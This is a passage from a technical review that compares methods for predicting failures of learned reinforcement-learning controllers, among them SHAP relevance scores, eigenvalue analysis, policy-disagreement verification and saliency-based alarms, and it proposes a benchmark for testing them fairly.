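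The participants were members of the public, and engineers who know a controller well might do better. But the maps are also part of the problem. Ghosts matter to an agent that has to survive and to one that has to die, so a map that shows only the strength of an influence can look the same for both. Showing whether each influence is positive or negative would distinguish these two agents, but not the two pendulum policies that settle at different angles. The video worked best, probably because it showed what the agent did next.

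Another way to identify a goal is to give the policy a choice. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. They then put two objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. For each agent, they fitted one score per object, and these scores predicted the preferred object in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent goals, even for combinations that never occurred in training. Agents trained in two stages still favoured features of their first target after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them.

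Brown and Young also predict these preferences from the training history, using a simple model of how the value of each shape and colour changes during training. Their agents move in discrete steps, but the choice test doesn't depend on that. Xing and colleagues' robot arm faced a similar choice when the camera position indicated one object and the instruction another.

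## Testing which analysis predicts failure better

Brown and Young's scores predicted choices that their agents had not yet made. Researchers have rarely tested analyses of neural controllers this way. Bøhn and colleagues examined their drone policy's gains only after the flights. Cyranka and colleagues searched directly for bad trajectories, so they found failures rather than predicting them.

### Misses, false alarms and hindsight

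An analysis predicts failure if engineers finish it before deployment and it ranks policies, or the starting states of one policy, by how likely they are to lead to failure. The engineers also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure and how long they will watch for one.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 policies will fail. Analysis A flags 20 policies, and 8 of these fail. It misses the other 2 failures and raises 12 false alarms (safe policies that it flags). Its recall, the share of failures that it catches, is 80 percent, and its precision, the share of flagged policies that fail, is 40 percent. Analysis B flags only 5 policies, all of which fail, so its recall is 50 percent and its precision is 100 percent. If a failure destroys an aircraft and a false alarm adds a week of testing, A is the better choice.

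Precision also depends on how common failures are. Suppose 10 policies will again fail, but out of 1,000, and A flags the same shares of failing and safe policies as before. It flags 8 failing policies and 132 safe ones, so its precision drops to 6 percent. An analysis that looks useful on bad policies may therefore produce mostly false alarms on well-trained ones.

Any analysis looks better in hindsight. Suppose a policy has 20 inputs, and each input's relevance score looks odd in 5 percent of safe flights, independently of the others. At least one score will then look odd in 64 percent of safe flights, so finding an odd score after a crash explains little. The same would happen with eigenvalues calculated at 20 operating points. An engineer can avoid this problem by choosing the warning sign beforehand and counting how often it appears in runs that end well. This count matters for Li and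 Maulik's lander, whose warning sign also appeared in the runs that recovered.

No published study appears to have compared how well relevance methods and control analyses predict the same failures in the same controllers. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) points out that interventions on learned flow controllers would allow a direct comparison with classical controllers, whose gains and delays are explicit. The closest experiments test only one of the two approaches, or test other analyses, and they differ in their ground truth, the outcome they check the analysis against.

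### Can SHAP predict which dead sensor does the most harm?

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for each of six simulated tasks with continuous commands: a lunar lander, a swimmer, and four robots that hop, walk or run. They measured each input's importance by the average size of its SHAP values over 1,000 states. Then they replaced one input at a time with its average value, ran the same policy for 100 episodes, and used the return as the ground truth. A replaced input is like a sensor stuck at one reading, so the experiment tests how well SHAP values predict the effect of a sensor failure.

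If SHAP ranked the inputs well, the return should fall as the importance of the missing input rises, giving a correlation near −1. The correlation was −0.91 for the swimmer and −0.83 for the lander. For three of the legged robots it was between −0.53 and −0.69, and for the hopping robot it was −0.04.

The misses are more worrying than the average, because some inputs with low importance scores kept a robot upright, and it fell over without them. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that such misses are more common in tasks where a robot can fall suddenly, and that interactions between inputs may be a reason. The hopping robot's low correlation also has a milder explanation, which is that losing any of its 11 inputs cut the return by almost the same large amount, so there was little difference to rank them by.

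For the pendulum, we can answer the same question by computing eigenvalues. If the angle sensor sticks at zero, the angle gain disappears, one eigenvalue becomes 0.62, and the rod falls. If the rate sensor sticks at zero, the eigenvalues are ±i and the rod swings without settling. A ranking of the two inputs would not show that both faults cause failure. Analyzing a walking robot this way would require a version of the calculation for periodic motion.

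Engelhardt and colleagues also trained hopping robots from scratch without one of the inputs. Most scored about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original policy, which had all the inputs. This supports the earlier objection to Taghian Jazi's use of newly trained agents.

SHAP can also be used to look for an implausible ranking of inputs. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a controller for air compressors trained for only five iterations relied most on the level of one compressor, while mature controllers relied most on the pressure and the forecast. The researchers conclude that attributions are meaningful only after the agent has learned plausible control logic. To predict failure, one could treat an odd ranking as a warning. But this is a single case, and a few test runs would probably have exposed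 such a poor controller anyway.

### Policies that disagree

The best evidence for ranking whole policies before deployment comes from a method that uses neither relevance scores nor a plant model. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, start from the idea that good policies resemble one another, while each bad policy fails in its own way. Their method has four steps:

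1. Train many networks that differ only in their random seed, and keep 16 that earn a high return in training.
2. For each pair, use a verifier to find the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in a wider range of inputs.
3. Average these differences to get a disagreement score for each network.
4. Remove the quarter with the highest scores, and repeat until the remaining scores are similar.

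The ground truth was each policy's average return in a changed environment. On cart-pole with a longer, shifted track, 11 of the 16 policies did badly. The method removed all 11 and kept 3 of the 5 good ones. In a task where a car must climb out of a valley, it removed all 4 failing policies but kept only 5 of the 12 good ones. In a task where a network sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, it removed all 9 failing policies and kept 3 of the 7 good ones.

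The method therefore had no misses and 13 false alarms. Picking the same number of survivors at random would have had a 2 percent chance of selecting only good ones on cart-pole, 6 percent for the internet controller and 18 percent for the car. The car result is weak evidence by itself, but the three results together are unlikely to be due to luck.

The earlier argument from two plants shows that no single rule works for every plant, but a ranking of policies trained for the same plant could still be useful. Such a ranking could miss a fault that all the policies share. For example, sixteen drone policies trained in the same optimistic simulator could agree closely and all oscillate in flight.

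### Saliency as an alarm

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares alarms for a network that steers a simulated car from camera images. It tests them against 265 recorded failures in which the car left the road because of bad weather or defects deliberately introduced into the network. An alarm counts as correct if it comes in the last one, two or three seconds before the failure.

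ThirdEye, an alarm that uses attention maps, a form of saliency map, had an average recall of 88 percent and an average precision of 24 percent. An autoencoder, which measures how unfamiliar an image looks, had 79 percent recall and 60 percent precision. The best alarm went off when an ensemble of 50 separately trained steering networks disagreed, and it had 94 percent recall and 96 percent precision. ThirdEye was also about 105 times slower than the ensembles.

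The strongest evidence for saliency comes from the defective networks. They drove in normal sunny weather, so the images showed little sign of trouble. ThirdEye caught 95 percent of their failures and the autoencoder only 57 percent, which suggests that the attention maps contained information about the network that the images lacked. The ensembles caught 92 to 95 percent, with far fewer false alarms.

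Grewal and colleagues chose the best alarm threshold for each method after seeing its results, which overstates how well they all perform. None of the alarms used the car's position and heading, although a simple formula could use these to estimate when the car will cross the edge of the road. A warning three seconds ahead also does not help in choosing between policies before deployment.

An earlier attempt, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), trained a second network to predict steering-angle error from the saliency map. The ground truth was the error in individual commands rather than failure on the road, and the results were preliminary.

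### Which moments matter

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) score time steps instead of inputs. Using only recorded states, actions and rewards, they fit a model that predicts an episode's final reward and gives each time step a weight. As ground truth, they measure how the reward changes when they change the agent's actions at the highest-weighted steps. They tested the method on the video game Pong and on two contests between simulated bodies.

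In one experiment, agents had to act randomly at the 30 steps judged most important in games they had won. The Pong agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 when the steps were chosen using saliency methods. In the two contests, win rates fell by 35 and 43 points, compared with 29 and 38. The saliency methods were applied to a second network that predicted the reward, not to the policy, so the comparison is weak evidence about relevance scores for commands. The main results also don't show the effect of random actions at randomly chosen steps.

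Guo and colleagues then tried to repair the policies. They replayed lost games with random actions at the critical steps, stored the actions that led to a win, and let the agent use them whenever it met nearly the same state. This raised the win rate by only 1 to 3 points. They got a larger gain in a contest where the opponent had learned to fall to the ground, which made the runner stumble. Hiding the opponent from the runner at the critical steps raised the runner's win rate by 35 points, compared with 13 when they chose the steps with saliency methods.

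A high weight marks a moment when a wrong action would be very harmful, but the policy may act correctly there every time. EDGE could therefore help engineers decide when a lost command or a gust would do the most harm. However, the repairs had to be learned from lost games, so they came after the failures.

### Explaining a verified policy, and measuring familiarity

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) used the strictest ground truth. Its policy drives a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. Gross and Spieker used a model checker, a program that works through every relevant state the policy can reach, to prove that the taxi always completes two jobs. They then built a graph with the neurons as nodes and the correlations between their outputs as links, and ranked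 the neurons by their connections to other well-connected neurons.

The top inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of finished jobs. After the researchers cut the connections from these inputs, the model checker computed a 0.25 probability of completing two jobs. They don't report cutting low-ranked inputs, so cutting almost any input might have done similar damage. The policy had also passed its check before they drew the graph, so this analysis explains a result they already knew. The taxi's moves are discrete, and the model checker can handle only a limited number of states.

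*Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (Yoshioka and Hashimoto, 2023) estimates how well an agent has learned a given state. The method starts with two identical networks. Training pushes their outputs apart in states that the agent learns from and keeps them close in randomly generated states. The difference between the outputs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the reliability. The method was tested in simulation on an agent that moves a point mass with nine possible forces, with whether it reached its goal as the ground truth. The agent always reached its goal when the reliability at the start was above 0.5.

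Most of the failures seem to have come from starts outside the training area, so distance from the goal might have predicted them equally well. The drone that oscillated only in the air shows that a controller can also fail in familiar situations.

Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, fitted a decision tree with a linear formula at each leaf to a policy that docks a simulated vessel. The tree runs alongside the policy and gives each input's contribution in real time, which SHAP can be too slow to do. The natural test of such a tree is how closely its outputs match the policy's commands. If its contributions matched the SHAP values, the two explanations would agree, but the policy could still steer the vessel into the quay.

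### What each method needs

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* concludes that no verification technique suits every purpose. The same is true of the wider set of methods in the table.

| Method | Needs | Failures it addresses | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance scores | Network (for SHAP, only its outputs) and sample states | Reliance on the wrong input | Nothing about the motion |
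| Eigenvalues and margins | Network's derivative, plant's derivatives at the equilibrium, target state | Divergence and oscillation near the equilibrium; steady error | Small deviations die away in the model, up to a stated delay or gain error |
| Lyapunov function | Full network, plant model, target state | Divergence, oscillation | Every start in a region settles in the model |
| Reachable sets | Full network, plant model, starting set, forbidden region | Entry into a forbidden region | No start in the set leads there within the horizon |
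| Search for bad trajectories, with proof | Full network, simulator, measure of badness | Oscillation, failure to settle | A bad trajectory exists in the simulator |
| Changing cues or offering choices | Running policy, altered environment, suspected cue or goal | Reliance on the wrong input, wrong goal | Nothing beyond the cases tried |
| Random simulations | Running policy, simulator, test for failure | Any failure that the test describes | A statistical limit on the failure rate for those starts |

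Each method depends on a specification, which is easy to overlook. Eigenvalue analysis requires only a target state, while reachability analysis requires someone to list every forbidden region. Relevance scores can be computed without a specification, but a person must then judge which inputs a sensible policy would use, and that judgement is effectively a specification.

### A fair test

The survey notes that verification over many time steps still lacks standard benchmarks. A test that compared both kinds of analysis could work as follows:

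1. The organisers train several hundred policies for each of several machines, varying the random seed, learning algorithm, network size and training delay. They keep only policies with a high return, as Amir and colleagues did.
2. They add policies with planted faults, such as a balancing policy that relies on motor temperature or one that learned from a reward for stillness.
3. They run every policy in a reference simulator and record each of the six kinds of failure, using definitions that they fixed beforehand.
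4. The analysts receive the networks, states recorded in training, a written specification and a simpler plant model, but no results from the reference simulator.
5. For each policy and each kind of failure, the analysts submit a probability, along with the starting states that they consider most dangerous.

The reference simulator must differ from the analysts' model, for example through motor lag, flexible joints or sensor noise. Otherwise any proof about the model would also hold for the test, and control analysis would be guaranteed to win on stability. The organisers could vary the size of this difference and measure how quickly the predictions get worse. Rankings based on relevance scores would not change, and they might beat control analysis once the model is inaccurate enough.

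The mix of failures could also decide the result in advance. If most policies oscillate, the test favours stability margins, and if most rely on a planted cue, it favours saliency. The organisers should therefore report a separate result for each kind of failure.

To predict failure from a heatmap, analysts who use relevance scores need a rule that turns it into a number. That number could be the share of relevance on inputs that are irrelevant under the specification. Control analysts have more obvious candidates, such as the delay margin or the size of the certified region, but they too must commit to a formula in advance. For instance, they must decide whether a failed proof counts as a warning or as no information.

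Equal computing budgets matter because the methods' running times differ so much. The survey reports that enumerating the unsafe inputs for one benchmark exactly took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic method covered 90.5 percent of them in 0.3 seconds. The budget should also include working hours, since building a plant model can take longer than analysing it. A second group of analysts could use relevance scores together with the plant model, to separate the value of the method from the value of the model.

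Each method should also have to beat baselines given the same budget. The simplest are the training return and a random ranking. Random simulations in the analysts' model are a stronger baseline, and an adversarial search for the worst starting states and disturbances should be better still at finding rare failures. Disagreement between networks should also be a baseline, given its results in the studies by Amir and colleagues and by Grewal and colleagues.

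Sixteen policies per task would be too few. The organisers would need roughly 100 failing policies for each kind of failure to measure a recall of about 80 percent to within 8 percentage points. That is feasible for a pendulum or a planar quadcopter, where current verifiers also work. Many of the control analyses would return no result for a walking robot with camera input. The scoring should count each of these as a missing prediction instead of leaving the robot out.
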